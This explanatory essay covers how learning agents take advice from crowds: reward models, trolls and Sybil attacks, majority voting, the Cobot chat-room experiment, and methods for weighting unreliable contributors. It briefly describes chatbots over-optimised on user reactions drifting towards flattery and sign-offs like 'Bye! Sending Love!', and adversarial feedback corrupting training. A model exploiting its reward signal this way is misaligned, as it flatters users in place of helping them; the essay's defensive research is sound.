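# Learning agents advised by crowds: malicious contributors, anonymity and unreliable advice

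## How a learning agent takes advice from a crowd

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to feedback. That feedback can come from a crowd, such as visitors to a chat room, paid workers on a website or the users of a chatbot. Crowds have taught programs in this way since at least 2000, and companies now use ratings from millions of users to adjust language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Crowd feedback is cheap, and people can judge qualities that nobody knows how to write as a rule, such as whether an answer is helpful.

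Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, define crowdsourcing for learning agents as enlisting a large number of people, from tens to tens of thousands, paid or unpaid and typically over the internet. They list three challenges: malicious users, anonymity, and large uncertainty about the value and reliability of the information. How much harm any of these does depends on how each person's advice reaches the agent.

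### Agents, policies and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models with human judgements, introduces the basic terms of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, say 65°F. The thermostat has two actions, turning the heater on and turning it off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, for instance "on below 70°F, otherwise off". At first it switches the heater at random and the temperature swings. Through reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, it shifts over many trials towards the actions that brought more reward.

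One common way of doing the shifting, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward action a will eventually bring in state s. After each step the program corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The number γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The rule has no term for the source of r. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0, and the estimate for "heater on at 65°F" is 0.5. A reward of 1 raises it to 0.55. If someone in the room sends a reward of −1 instead, it drops to 0.35, and it then takes three rewards of 1 to bring it back above 0.5.

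### The forms of advice

Advice is any help that reaches the agent from outside its own experience. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, separate guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past ones. They divide feedback into evaluative feedback, which rates how good an action was, and corrective feedback, which shows what the right action would have been. An office thermostat that takes advice from everyone in the room could receive all three kinds.

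An occupant might press a "good" or "bad" button. The program turns the press into a number and adds it to the ordinary reward. This method is called reward shaping. Bignold and colleagues describe an early example, Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated cook learned to bake a cake while a person watched and drew green or red bars. A bar's colour determined the sign of the reward, and its length determined the size. Even well-meant rewards can cause problems. If the occupants reward every move towards 70°F and deduct nothing for moves away, the thermostat can earn more by moving away from 70°F and back than by staying there. The standard fix is to assign each state a value and reward only the change in value from one state to the next, so that (leaving discounting aside) a round trip earns nothing.

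Or the occupant might say "turn the heater on now". This is action advice. When choosing what to do, the agent follows the suggestion, always or with some probability, instead of choosing for itself. Bignold and colleagues call this policy shaping. A correction, such as "you should have switched off at 69", comes after the action and gives more information than "bad" because it also names the better action. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, notes that a correction can train the policy directly or be turned into a comparison in which the corrected behaviour is preferred.

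In a comparison, the occupant looks at the temperature records of two evenings and picks the better one. A thumbs up or down rates a single evening. Both kinds of feedback usually train a separate model of what people like, and the agent then learns from that model. Timing matters for all advice that people give while the agent is running. If someone presses "bad" a moment late, after the heater has already gone off, they punish the thermostat for switching it off.

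### From comparisons to a reward model

A person cannot watch everything an agent does. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained a second program, called a reward model, to stand in for the person. They showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of an agent playing a video game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. Each answer took three to five seconds, and a whole task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The reward model learned to predict the contractors' answers, and the agent learned to maximise those predictions. The contractors judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

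A reward model gives every output a score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by reducing the total of a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), over all comparisons. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen output was two points ahead and 2.13 if it was two points behind.

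The model counts false comparisons along with honest ones. Suppose 100 honest people compare A with B and 90 choose A. If the model is fitted only to these votes, the gap between A and B is ln(90/10), or about 2.2 points. If 20 of the 100 are replaced by people who always choose B, A gets 72 votes and the gap shrinks to about 0.9, but A is still ahead. It would take 45 such people to reverse the order. False votes have more effect when honest opinion is closely divided. If it splits 55 to 45, ten such people are enough to reverse the order.

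Christiano and colleagues allowed for some error by assuming a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. This is a fair model of accidental mistakes, but it doesn't account for a contributor whose errors are all biased in the same direction.

For a language model, the state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole reply, and the reward model gives the reply a single score. Preference tuning then adjusts the language model to make outputs that people rated well more likely. Lambert explains that developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and heavy optimisation exploits its errors. Some newer methods skip the reward model and tune the language model directly on human comparisons.

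One-click reactions can be used in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used the hearts that people could leave on replies from the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies got one. The team assembled a million replies, with hearts over-represented at 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart. They then tuned a language model on three scores: hearts, plus helpfulness and safety, which were both learned from expert annotators. In a live test, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%, with some loss in helpfulness and safety scores. When optimized too hard for hearts, the model began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Han and colleagues also report that user feedback is occasionally adversarial. They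 left those examples in the training data and relied on the safety score to counteract them.

Most of the distortion in such signals probably arises without ill will. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, reports that people often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups scores long replies higher than questions. People also tend to click at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the model scores flattery higher too. The developers stopped optimising for these signals directly and kept them as an additional score for ranking candidate replies.

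### Malice, carelessness, error and disagreement

Suppose the office thermostat polls eleven occupants on whether the room is above 70°F. A troll, a contributor who deliberately gives false or harmful advice, looks at a thermometer and reports the opposite. A careless occupant presses whichever button is nearer. Another feels hot after running up the stairs and answers yes in good faith. People who rate text can make a similar mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

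Reliability is the probability that a contributor's advice is correct. On a yes-or-no question, a careless contributor's reliability is about one half, and a consistent troll's is zero. Below one half, advice misleads more often than it helps. Low reliability does not imply malice, since an honest contributor can also fall below one half on questions where appearances deceive. Motive still matters in practice, because better instructions may help an honest contributor who was misled, while a troll can use them to lie more convincingly.

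Advisers can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Someone who likes a room at 66°F has made no mistake, and nobody can judge how reliable their advice is until somebody decides whose comfort is the standard. Preference tuning makes that decision whether or not anyone intends it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral "human preference"; the resulting single score also depends on who was sampled and how the model was fitted. The survey adds that differing preferences can give people a reason to report strategically. An occupant who wants 70°F, and expects the thermostat to average everyone's requests down to 67°F, may ask for 80°F. That advice is deliberately false, but its aim is a comfortable room, so disagreement cannot always be clearly separated from malice.

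How much of this anyone can find out depends on how anonymous the contributors are. When contributors are named, the operator can tie advice to a real person, who has something to lose outside the system. A pseudonym is a lasting name that links a contributor's actions to each other but not to a real person. The operator can use this track record to estimate reliability, but a troll with a ruined record can switch to a new name. When contributors are unlinkable, the operator cannot connect one piece of advice to another, so there is no track record. Nor can the operator count the people giving advice, which leaves room for a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many by opening many accounts. The same contributor can also be more anonymous to one party than to another. For example, a paid worker may be known by name to the firm that pays them but only by a number to the laboratory that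 trains on their answers.

### The arithmetic of majority voting

The simplest defence against bad advice is to ask several people and go with the majority. If eleven contributors answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a reliability of 0.7, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If three of the eleven are trolls who always vote wrong, a correct majority needs at least six of the eight honest contributors to be right, which happens about 55% of the time.

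| Trolls among the eleven | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 6 | 0% |

With four trolls among eleven voters, the vote goes wrong two times in three, even though the other seven voters are honest. Trolls can swing a vote while outnumbered because they only need to cancel the margin by which honest contributors beat a coin toss. In a very large crowd with honest reliability of 0.7, the vote tips from right to wrong when trolls make up two sevenths of the crowd, about 29%. Careless voters do much less damage. Three voters who toss coins lower the accuracy of an eleven-person vote to about 85%, roughly the effect of one troll.

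According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Condorcet argued in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Secret ballots stop voters from copying one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that votes also go wrong together when they have a common cause, such as the same misleading evidence or the same distracting heat. In the office example, now without trolls, suppose the sun falls across the desks one day in five and makes people feel warmer than the room is. Each occupant is right 80% of the time on ordinary days and 30% of the time on sunny ones, so the average is still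 70%. The majority of eleven is right about 99% of the time on ordinary days and 8% on sunny days, or 81% overall, instead of the 92% it would reach if errors were independent. Asking a thousand people does not help, because the crowd is then almost always right on ordinary days and almost always wrong on sunny ones, which gives 80% overall. A troll who can plant one false report that the others believe may therefore do more harm than several who can only vote.

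## Cobot: a chat-room agent trained by 254 users

LambdaMOO is a text-only virtual world that Pavel Curtis started in 1990 at the research centre Xerox PARC. Users appear as characters in a large house. They type what they want to say, as well as verbs such as "hug" or "comfort", which others in the room see as actions. In September 1999 researchers at AT&T Labs connected a program called Cobot, which logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty people. At first Cobot only responded to others. It kept statistics on who interacted with whom, answered questions about those statistics and returned people's hugs. On 10 May 2000 the researchers let it start acting unprompted, with the users as its teachers. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, describe it as perhaps the first agent to learn successfully from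 rewards in an online community of this complexity.

### Nine actions and two kinds of reward

Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions. It could stay silent, comment on the mood of the room ("It sure is quiet") or introduce two users whom it had never seen interact. Four actions raised a topic, either by announcing that Cobot wanted to discuss sports or politics, or by quoting a sentence from the sports or politics section of the *Boston Globe*. The other two started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces, for instance, "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who feels the same joins in. Cobot made one kind of roll call from a noun in the recent conversation and the other from a verb phrase.

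Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at any time to send Cobot a positive or negative number. The researchers also counted verbs that people already used to show approval or disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave them less weight. Cobot chose from nine actions and credited all feedback to the last one it had taken.

This rule sometimes credited the wrong action, because Cobot went on answering questions and returning greetings as before. If Cobot quoted the sports pages, and a minute later somebody greeted it, got a greeting back and hugged it, the hug counted in favour of quoting the sports pages. Isbell and colleagues accepted such mistakes as noise. Cobot would also tell people which users interacted with it most, and users competed for places on that list; one boasted of having "worked SO hard" to overtake a rival. Hugging Cobot helped them climb the list, so some probably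 hugged it regardless of what it had just done.

### A separate value function for each user

Cobot kept a separate value function for each user, meaning a set of estimates of how much reward each action brings in each situation. Pooling all the feedback in a single function would have been the simplest design. A reward from one user changed only that user's function. Before acting, Cobot checked who was in the room, used each person's function to work out how likely each of the nine actions should be, mixed the resulting policies and drew an action from the mixture. People who had left the room had no influence until they came back.

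Suppose one user wants only roll calls and everyone else is indifferent, so that each of the others' policies gives the two roll-call actions a combined chance of two in nine, or 22%. If Cobot takes a simple average of the policies of the users present, it starts a roll call 61% of the time when the enthusiast is there with one other person, and 30% of the time when there are nine others. When the enthusiast leaves, the chance returns to 22%. Once the enthusiast's policy consists entirely of roll calls, further rewards make no difference.

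Isbell and colleagues give three reasons for the design. First, people differ in what they like, so who is present matters more than almost anything else about the situation. A single function could take the list of people present as an input, but Cobot would then have to learn from experience how important that list was. Second, feedback was scarce, at fewer than 700 events a month, and users would lose interest in teaching an agent that did not visibly respond. About 250 users, each present or absent, can form more than 10^75 combinations, far too many to learn about one by one. Third, the researchers expected a few people to give far more feedback than the rest, and did not want those people's tastes to dominate Cobot's behaviour.

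For the details of the mixing, the Cobot papers refer to Shelton, in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*. Shelton starts from the problem that rewards from different people are not comparable. Someone who habitually sends rewards twice as large as everyone else's should not get twice the control. The method therefore gives each person present the same total influence, and sets the chance of action a in situation x to

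π(x, a) = Σ α_s(x) v_s(x, a) / Σ α_s(x)

where the sums run over the people present. Here v_s(x, a) is person s's vote for the action, and the votes in any one situation add up to 1. The number α_s(x) is the part of the person's influence that goes to this situation, and these parts add up to 1 over all situations. Someone who cares only about what happens in one situation can put all their influence there. The users do not cast these votes themselves. The program estimates what each person wants from the rewards they have given, and then votes on everyone's behalf, adjusting the votes until no person could do better by changing theirs alone.

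Shelton's program has to store people's wishes separately from their votes because people come and go. In one of Shelton's examples, one person wants only action A and another wants an even mix of A and B. The program can satisfy the second person by voting B for them, which balances the first person's vote for A and gives an even mix. If the first person leaves and the old votes stand, the agent does only B, which nobody wants. The program instead recalculates the votes for whoever remains and returns to the even mix.

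This scheme seems to guarantee only that people cannot gain by changing their own vote while all the other votes stay fixed. Shelton makes the broader claim that nobody could gain by "lying" about their rewards, but a person who sends false rewards also changes how the program votes for everyone else, which may sometimes benefit that person. Shelton tested the method only in small simulations, without human users. The method also does not distinguish trolls from other users. It treats a wish to annoy the room as one more preference and gives it an equal share of the influence, which is a tenth in a room of ten and half in a room of two.

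Separate value functions stop one person's teaching from spreading to others. One participant, User P, followed Cobot to its home room and trained it there. Cobot was usually alone in that room and acted even more often than in the Living Room. With a pooled value function, this private training could have changed how Cobot treated everyone. Instead, it affected Cobot only when User P was around.

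### Why the design needs lasting names

Cobot could keep a value function for a user only if it recognised that user across visits. LambdaMOO made this possible by giving people lasting characters. According to a Stanford University history of the site, LambdaMOO had moved to a registration system in which newcomers emailed the administrators to ask for a character. In *Mudding*, an account of the site's early life, Curtis reports that no command revealed a player's real identity to other users, and calls this "perfect anonymity". "Pseudonymity" is more exact, since a character's actions could be linked to each other. Curtis adds that players could rename themselves whenever they liked, so a dependable record would have to follow the account and not the displayed name.

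If users had been anonymous and their rewards could not be linked, Cobot would have had well over a thousand reward functions with one or two events in each. It could have learned only by pooling them, which would have removed the limit on heavy contributors. Even with lasting names, the limit applies to each character rather than each person, so somebody who brought three characters into the Living Room would have had three shares of the influence. Registration by email makes this harder but does not prevent it.

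### What Cobot learned in five months

From 10 May to 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these unprompted actions, about one every three and a half minutes. It received 3,171 reward and punishment events, so roughly one action in twenty drew any response. The events came from 254 users and were spread as unevenly as the researchers had expected. Of these users, 218 gave 20 events or fewer, and 15 gave 50 or more. One person, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, responded to 594 actions, nearly a fifth of all those that got a response.

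User M loved roll calls, and Cobot's learned policy for User M chose them with a probability of 0.99. Almost all of that probability must have gone to one of the two kinds of roll call, because an even split would have made the policy far less concentrated than the researchers measured. User S, with 69 events, preferred comments on the mood of the room. Cobot's policy for User S chose these with a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 if all nine actions were equally likely. When either user came in, Cobot's behaviour shifted markedly towards that person's favourites, and it shifted back when they left.

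For a few users, Cobot also learned when an action was welcome. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several, or when Cobot repeated an old one. User C's feedback depended on whether other people were making roll calls at the time.

For the vast majority of users, however, the learned policy stayed close to the uniform one it started from, with all nine actions about equally likely. Isbell and colleagues suggest that most people gave too little feedback to reveal a preference, and may not have had a consistent one. The first explanation is plausible, since someone who gave 20 feedback events supplied only about two per action, even before dividing them among different situations. Keeping a separate function for each user limited the influence of heavy contributors, but it made the shortage worse for the many people who gave little feedback, because Cobot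 could not use what it had learned from one person to make a better first guess about another. If nearly everyone had hated the newspaper quotations, Cobot would still have had to learn this again from each newcomer.

### Why average reward fell

Average reward usually rises when reinforcement learning is working, but Cobot's fell over the five months. The total amount of feedback, counting a punishment the same as a reward, fell too. If people had simply grown annoyed, punishments should have replaced the missing rewards and kept the total from falling.

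Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, offer two explanations. One is that once Cobot mostly did what a user wanted, that user saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot was by then matching their preferences. The other explanation is that tastes change. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and a feature that amused them could irritate them a few months later. The researchers planned to add new actions to keep Cobot fresh.

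The record of Users M and S shows that reward can fall while an agent gets better at pleasing the people who trained it. It is weaker evidence about the other 252 users. Many of them may have tried the reward command a few times and got bored with it, whether or not they liked Cobot. The feedback alone is not enough to tell whether reward declined because users were content or because they lost interest.

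Silence can also mislead the learner. A Q-learning program with α = 0.1 and γ = 0 that treats silence as a reward of zero will lower its estimate for an action from 0.5 to about 0.17 after ten unrewarded repetitions, even if the user still likes the action. Cobot used a different algorithm, and its policy for User M survived the drop in feedback, but any agent that learns from voluntary reactions relies on some assumption about what silence means.

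Since average reward was a poor guide, the researchers compared three things for each of their two main trainers: how much the person had rewarded each action, how likely the learned policy was to choose it, and how often Cobot actually took it in that person's presence. The three rankings of the nine actions agreed almost perfectly for User M and very strongly for User S. This is good evidence that Cobot learned what these two people had taught it, and that its behaviour still reflected their wishes after the mixing. But there was no control group, such as a second Cobot that chose its actions at random, so the results don't show whether the training made the Living Room as a whole enjoy Cobot more. The trial also couldn't be repeated under the same conditions, because the community had already met Cobot, and Isbell and colleagues call replication virtually impossible. In 2000 they described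 their results as "preliminary but compelling", which seems fair for two or three devoted trainers.

### Nuisance, privacy and guests

Most of the trouble around Cobot was noise. People could flood the room by repeatedly asking it questions aloud, and the researchers saw no way to prevent this. Any user could silence Cobot for a random length of time, during which it only whispered. If a player kept causing trouble, Cobot's owners or any of a set of trusted regulars could tell it to ignore that player. Cobot then refused to interact with them, except to mention occasionally that it was ignoring them. The earlier paper *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) already describes this power, so it predates the reward learning. The ignore command relied on people who knew the room and could recognise a pest, whereas developers of later public chatbots have tried to filter hostile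 users automatically by their record.

To protect privacy, Cobot recorded only what happened in its presence, did not repeat conversations word for word, and generally let people ask only about themselves. Users could also opt out of its statistical models, but Cobot still answered when they approached it. Most people did not tell casual acquaintances on the site who they were, and Cobot did not need their real identities, since a persistent character was enough for a value function.

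Guest accounts did not fit this arrangement. TECFA's *Getting a user name*, a University of Geneva guide, explains that anyone could connect to worlds of this type as a guest without a password. LambdaMOO's guests tended to arrive in a closet next to the Living Room, so Cobot met many of them, under names such as Technicolor_Guest. The researchers' map of who interacted with whom shows each guest name as a single point, even though different visitors could use it on different days. If Cobot pooled rewards by name in the same way, its value function for a guest name combined different visitors' preferences, and each new visitor inherited what earlier ones had taught it. The Cobot papers do not explain whether guests' rewards counted, or whether any of the 254 users were guests. Ignoring a troublesome guest would have worked poorly, because it could shut out the next visitor with that name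 while the troll returned under another.

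## Experiments in estimating which contributors to trust

Cobot's designers gave every user in the room the same influence. The users were expressing tastes, so there was no correct answer to check them against. Many other tasks do have correct answers. For example, Pac-Man should avoid the ghost, and a sorting robot should put heavy objects in the box meant for them. On such tasks an agent can estimate each contributor's reliability while it learns, and give the more reliable people more weight.

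### Error rates without an answer key

The basic method is older than crowdsourcing. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) dealt with errors in patient records. It gave a way to estimate how often each observer was wrong when nobody knew the patient's true response. This is difficult because finding the reliable observers requires the true answers, which must themselves be estimated from the observers' reports. The procedure therefore alternates between two steps, which the crowdsourcing company Toloka describes in its software documentation. One step estimates the true answers from people's responses and the current estimates of their error rates. The other re-estimates the error rates from the responses and the current answers.

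Suppose five people answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions, and the program starts by taking the majority's answer to each. Ann and Ben each match the majority on 18 questions, and the other three match it on 12 each. The program therefore first estimates reliability as 0.9 for Ann and Ben and 0.6 for the rest. On two questions, Ann and Ben both said yes and the other three said no. If the true answer is yes, the chance of that pattern is 0.9² × 0.4³, or about 5.2%. If it is no, the chance is 0.1² × 0.6³, or about 0.2%. Yes is 24 times as likely, so the program now overrules the majority on both questions. Measured against the new answers, Ann and Ben are each right on all 20 questions, and the others are each right on 10, no better than guessing.

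The full method, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", keeps a probability for each answer instead of committing to the more likely one. It also keeps a separate error rate for each true answer, which makes it possible to identify someone who says yes too readily.

### How much a vote should weigh

An agent that learns by trial and error also has to combine advice with its own experience. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) had a teacher label the agent's actions "right" or "wrong". They treated these labels as evidence about which action is best, whereas earlier methods turned such labels into rewards.

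Let C be the teacher's reliability, and suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action really is best, the probability of those labels is C^r (1−C)^w. If it is not, the probability is (1−C)^r C^w. With even odds to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(best) = C^r (1−C)^w / [ C^r (1−C)^w + (1−C)^r C^w ]

Dividing the top and bottom by C^w (1−C)^w leaves a formula that depends only on the difference Δ = r − w:

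P(best) = C^Δ / ( C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ )

With C at 0.8, an action with one more "right" label than "wrong" ones is 80% likely to be best, and an action with two more is 94% likely. Ten "right" labels and eight "wrong" ones therefore give the same 94% as two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones.

The odds that the action is best are (C/(1−C))^Δ, so the log-odds are Δ × log(C/(1−C)). Each label therefore adds or subtracts a fixed weight, log(C/(1−C)), from the log-odds. When several people give labels and their errors are independent, the weights add up.

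| Reliability | Weight of one "right" label |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 |

Suppose one contributor with a reliability of 0.8 says "right" and three with 0.6 say "wrong". The single contributor has a weight of 1.39 and the three have a combined weight of 1.22, so the action is 54% likely to be best, although a majority vote would have rejected it. A contributor with a reliability of 0.2 has a negative weight, and their "right" counts as much as a "wrong" from someone at 0.8. A consistent troll's advice is therefore useful once the agent has learned to invert it.

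If only one action can be best, labelling one action "wrong" also counts in favour of the others. The agent multiplies each action's probability based on the labels by its probability based on the agent's own experience, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a thermostat's experience gives "heater on" a probability of 30% and "heater off" 70%, and a contributor whose labels are correct 80% of the time labels "on" as right. The products are 0.24 for "on" and 0.14 for "off", so the probability of "on" rises to 63%.

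Griffith and colleagues tested the rule on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, the agent achieved 77% of the possible improvement over unadvised learning in Pac-Man and 45% in Frogger. The best of three rival methods, all of which turned labels into reward values, reached 58% and 16%. When the teacher's reliability was only 0.55, the rule's gains fell to 21% and 16% but were still larger than the rivals' gains. However, when the teacher labelled half the actions with a reliability of 0.8, one rival did better in Pac-Man, with 25% against the rule's 13%.

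The researchers had to tell the agent the value of C. When they told it 0.55 and the true value was 0.8, the agent learned barely faster than it did without advice. Overestimates did no harm in these games, and Griffith and colleagues recommend erring slightly on the high side. That is risky if the crowd includes trolls. An agent that assumes 0.8 for a contributor whose true value is 0.2 gives the advice the right amount of weight but follows it when it should do the opposite.

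### Checking advice against the agent's own rewards

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, let the agent take labels from several people and estimate C for each. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) had already proposed both extensions. The estimate is a close relative of Dawid and Skene's. If an action has r "right" and w "wrong" labels from one person, and the program currently gives it a probability P of being best, the new estimate for that action is

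C = [ P r + (1−P) w ] / (r + w)

Someone who has given eight "right" labels and two "wrong" ones gets 0.74 if the program is 90% sure that the action is best, and 0.26 if the program is 90% sure that the action is not best. Because P depends partly on C, the program repeats the calculation and averages the results over the situations it meets. P also depends on the rewards the agent has collected in the game, which no contributor controls, so the agent can discover that most of its advisers are wrong.

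In a Pac-Man test with eight simulated trainers, with reliabilities from 0.2 to 0.9, the agent's estimates of all eight reliabilities converged to the true values. The agent learned faster than one without advice and one that assumed a reliability of 0.8 for every trainer. When Yamagata and colleagues tested trainers one at a time, a trainer with a reliability of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8. If the eight reliabilities were evenly spaced, their average was 0.55, and inverting the advice of the three trainers below 0.5 raises it to 0.7.

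Love, Ajoodha and Rosman, in *Should I Trust You?*, took a similar approach with an algorithm called CLUE, for problems in which each decision stands alone. The agent sees one of 1,024 situations, picks one of eight actions and receives a reward. Simulated experts may then recommend an action for that situation. The agent counts a recommendation as correct if it matches the action the agent currently rates highest. An expert with x correct recommendations out of n has an estimated reliability of (x + 1)/(n + 2), so every expert starts at one half.

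Love and colleagues ran 80,000 trials in each of 100 randomly generated environments. With one expert who was always right, an agent that simply obeyed learned fastest, and CLUE came second, ahead of an agent without advice. With one expert who was always wrong, the obedient agent never learned to act well, while CLUE did about as well as with no advice at all. CLUE did even better with a mixed panel of seven than with the single perfect expert. It ranked all seven correctly:

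| True reliability | CLUE's final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.82 |

The estimates of contributors' reliability tend towards the middle of the range. This is because the agent knows too little early in training to judge advice well, and a simple count gives those early judgements as much weight as later ones.

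With eight actions to choose from, inverted advice is worth much less than in a yes-or-no task, because an expert who is always wrong rules out only one action and leaves seven. The accuracy below which advice misleads is also lower. Choosing at random is right one time in eight, so an expert who is right with probability 0.25 is twice as good as chance, but the formula in *Should I Trust You?* treats that expert's recommendation as evidence against the action. *Harnessing the wisdom of an unreliable crowd for autonomous decision making*, a poster by Love, Ajoodha and Rosman on the same algorithm, corrects this by dividing the chance of error among the seven other actions.

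Giving advice takes people time, so it also matters what the agent asks about. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had the agent request labels only for the actions it was least sure about. Their four simulated trainers had reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. One task was to dose insulin for virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. During training, the virtual adult's blood glucose was in the healthy range 61% of the time without advice, 80% with labels on randomly chosen actions and 89% with labels on the uncertain ones. The order was the same for the other two patients, a child and an adolescent, and for all three most of the gain came from having advice at all. In a taxi game with many good routes, choosing which actions to ask about made almost no difference.

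Asking about uncertain actions probably makes it harder for the agent to spot a troll at first, because its own experience is least useful there for detecting a false label. It can reassess the contributor only after it has learned more about the action.

### People who are right about some things

A single reliability score for each contributor can hide differences between kinds of advice. Suppose a contributor is right nine times in ten about how to grasp an object and one time in ten about which box it belongs in. If the two kinds of advice are equally common, the average is 0.5, and the agent ignores the contributor completely. With two separate scores, the agent could follow the advice on grasping and invert the advice on boxes.

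Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, estimated trust separately for each situation. They scored advice on three signs that it might be bad: the person contradicted their own earlier advice, the agent had earned more reward by doing something else, or the person hesitated or looked unsure. The agent's trust in a piece of advice was the lowest of the three scores. When that score was low, the agent rejected the advice rather than inverting it.

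This is the only experiment in the group in which real people gave the advice; the others used simulated contributors. Twenty-eight participants, one at a time, advised a robot that had to sort objects by weight. In one task the objects were blue or orange and the boxes had matching labels, but colour had nothing to do with weight. As the researchers intended, participants gave mostly sound advice on approaching and grasping objects, and much worse advice on choosing a box. The researchers then used the recorded advice to train learning programs. A program that checked for contradictions and compared rewards in each situation learned faster than one that simply relied less on advice over time.

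Consistent errors were harder to handle. In a simulated grid world, Scherf and colleagues gave the agent correct advice everywhere except in one square. The method worked well when the bad advice for that square varied, but if the advice was the same every time, the agent learned more slowly than it would have with no advice, unless the simulation also supplied signs of hesitation.

Real participants did not always hesitate when they were wrong. In the coloured-object task without feedback, they took a median of 1.60 seconds to choose a box, often the wrong one, and 1.81 seconds to give other advice. In another task, participants knew that weight mattered but had to guess it for unfamiliar objects. They took 2.56 seconds for those objects and 1.17 for familiar ones. Response time seems to detect doubt, which is absent both in people who are confidently mistaken and in trolls who have decided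 in advance what to say.

### Agreement cannot identify the honest side

Language models seldom have a score like Pac-Man's to check advice against, because people's judgements are the only measure of whether an answer is helpful. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, studied this harder case in simulated robots that learn only from comparisons. They gave each contributor k a trust value α_k and put it into the Bradley–Terry formula:

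P(k prefers A to B) = σ( α_k (r_A − r_B) )

If A leads B by two points, a contributor with a trust of 1 chooses A 88% of the time, one with a trust of 0 chooses it 50% of the time, and one with a trust of −1 chooses it 12% of the time. The program learns the trust values and the reward model together, so a contributor who consistently votes against the scores it is learning gets negative trust, and the program then treats their vote for A as evidence for B.

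In one test, three of four simulated contributors were reliable and one always preferred the worse behaviour. A method that estimated which contributors to trust trained a robot arm to move an object to its target about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an arm trained on the true reward. A standard method that trusted everyone equally almost never succeeded. In a walking task with few comparisons, a consistent liar was usually more useful than someone who answered at random. With 500 comparisons from five contributors, replacing one random answerer with a liar raised the average score from 263 to 533.

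The method depends on reliable contributors outnumbering adversaries. It learned the correct direction in all 200 runs with three reliable contributors and one adversary, but with those numbers swapped it learned the reverse in all 200, trusting the adversaries and inverting the reliable contributor's answers. Across every possible mix of ten contributors, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable contributors outnumbered adversaries and failed when adversaries outnumbered them. Contributors who answered at random hardly affected the result. The method is still a large improvement on a simple majority vote, which a minority of adversaries can swing.

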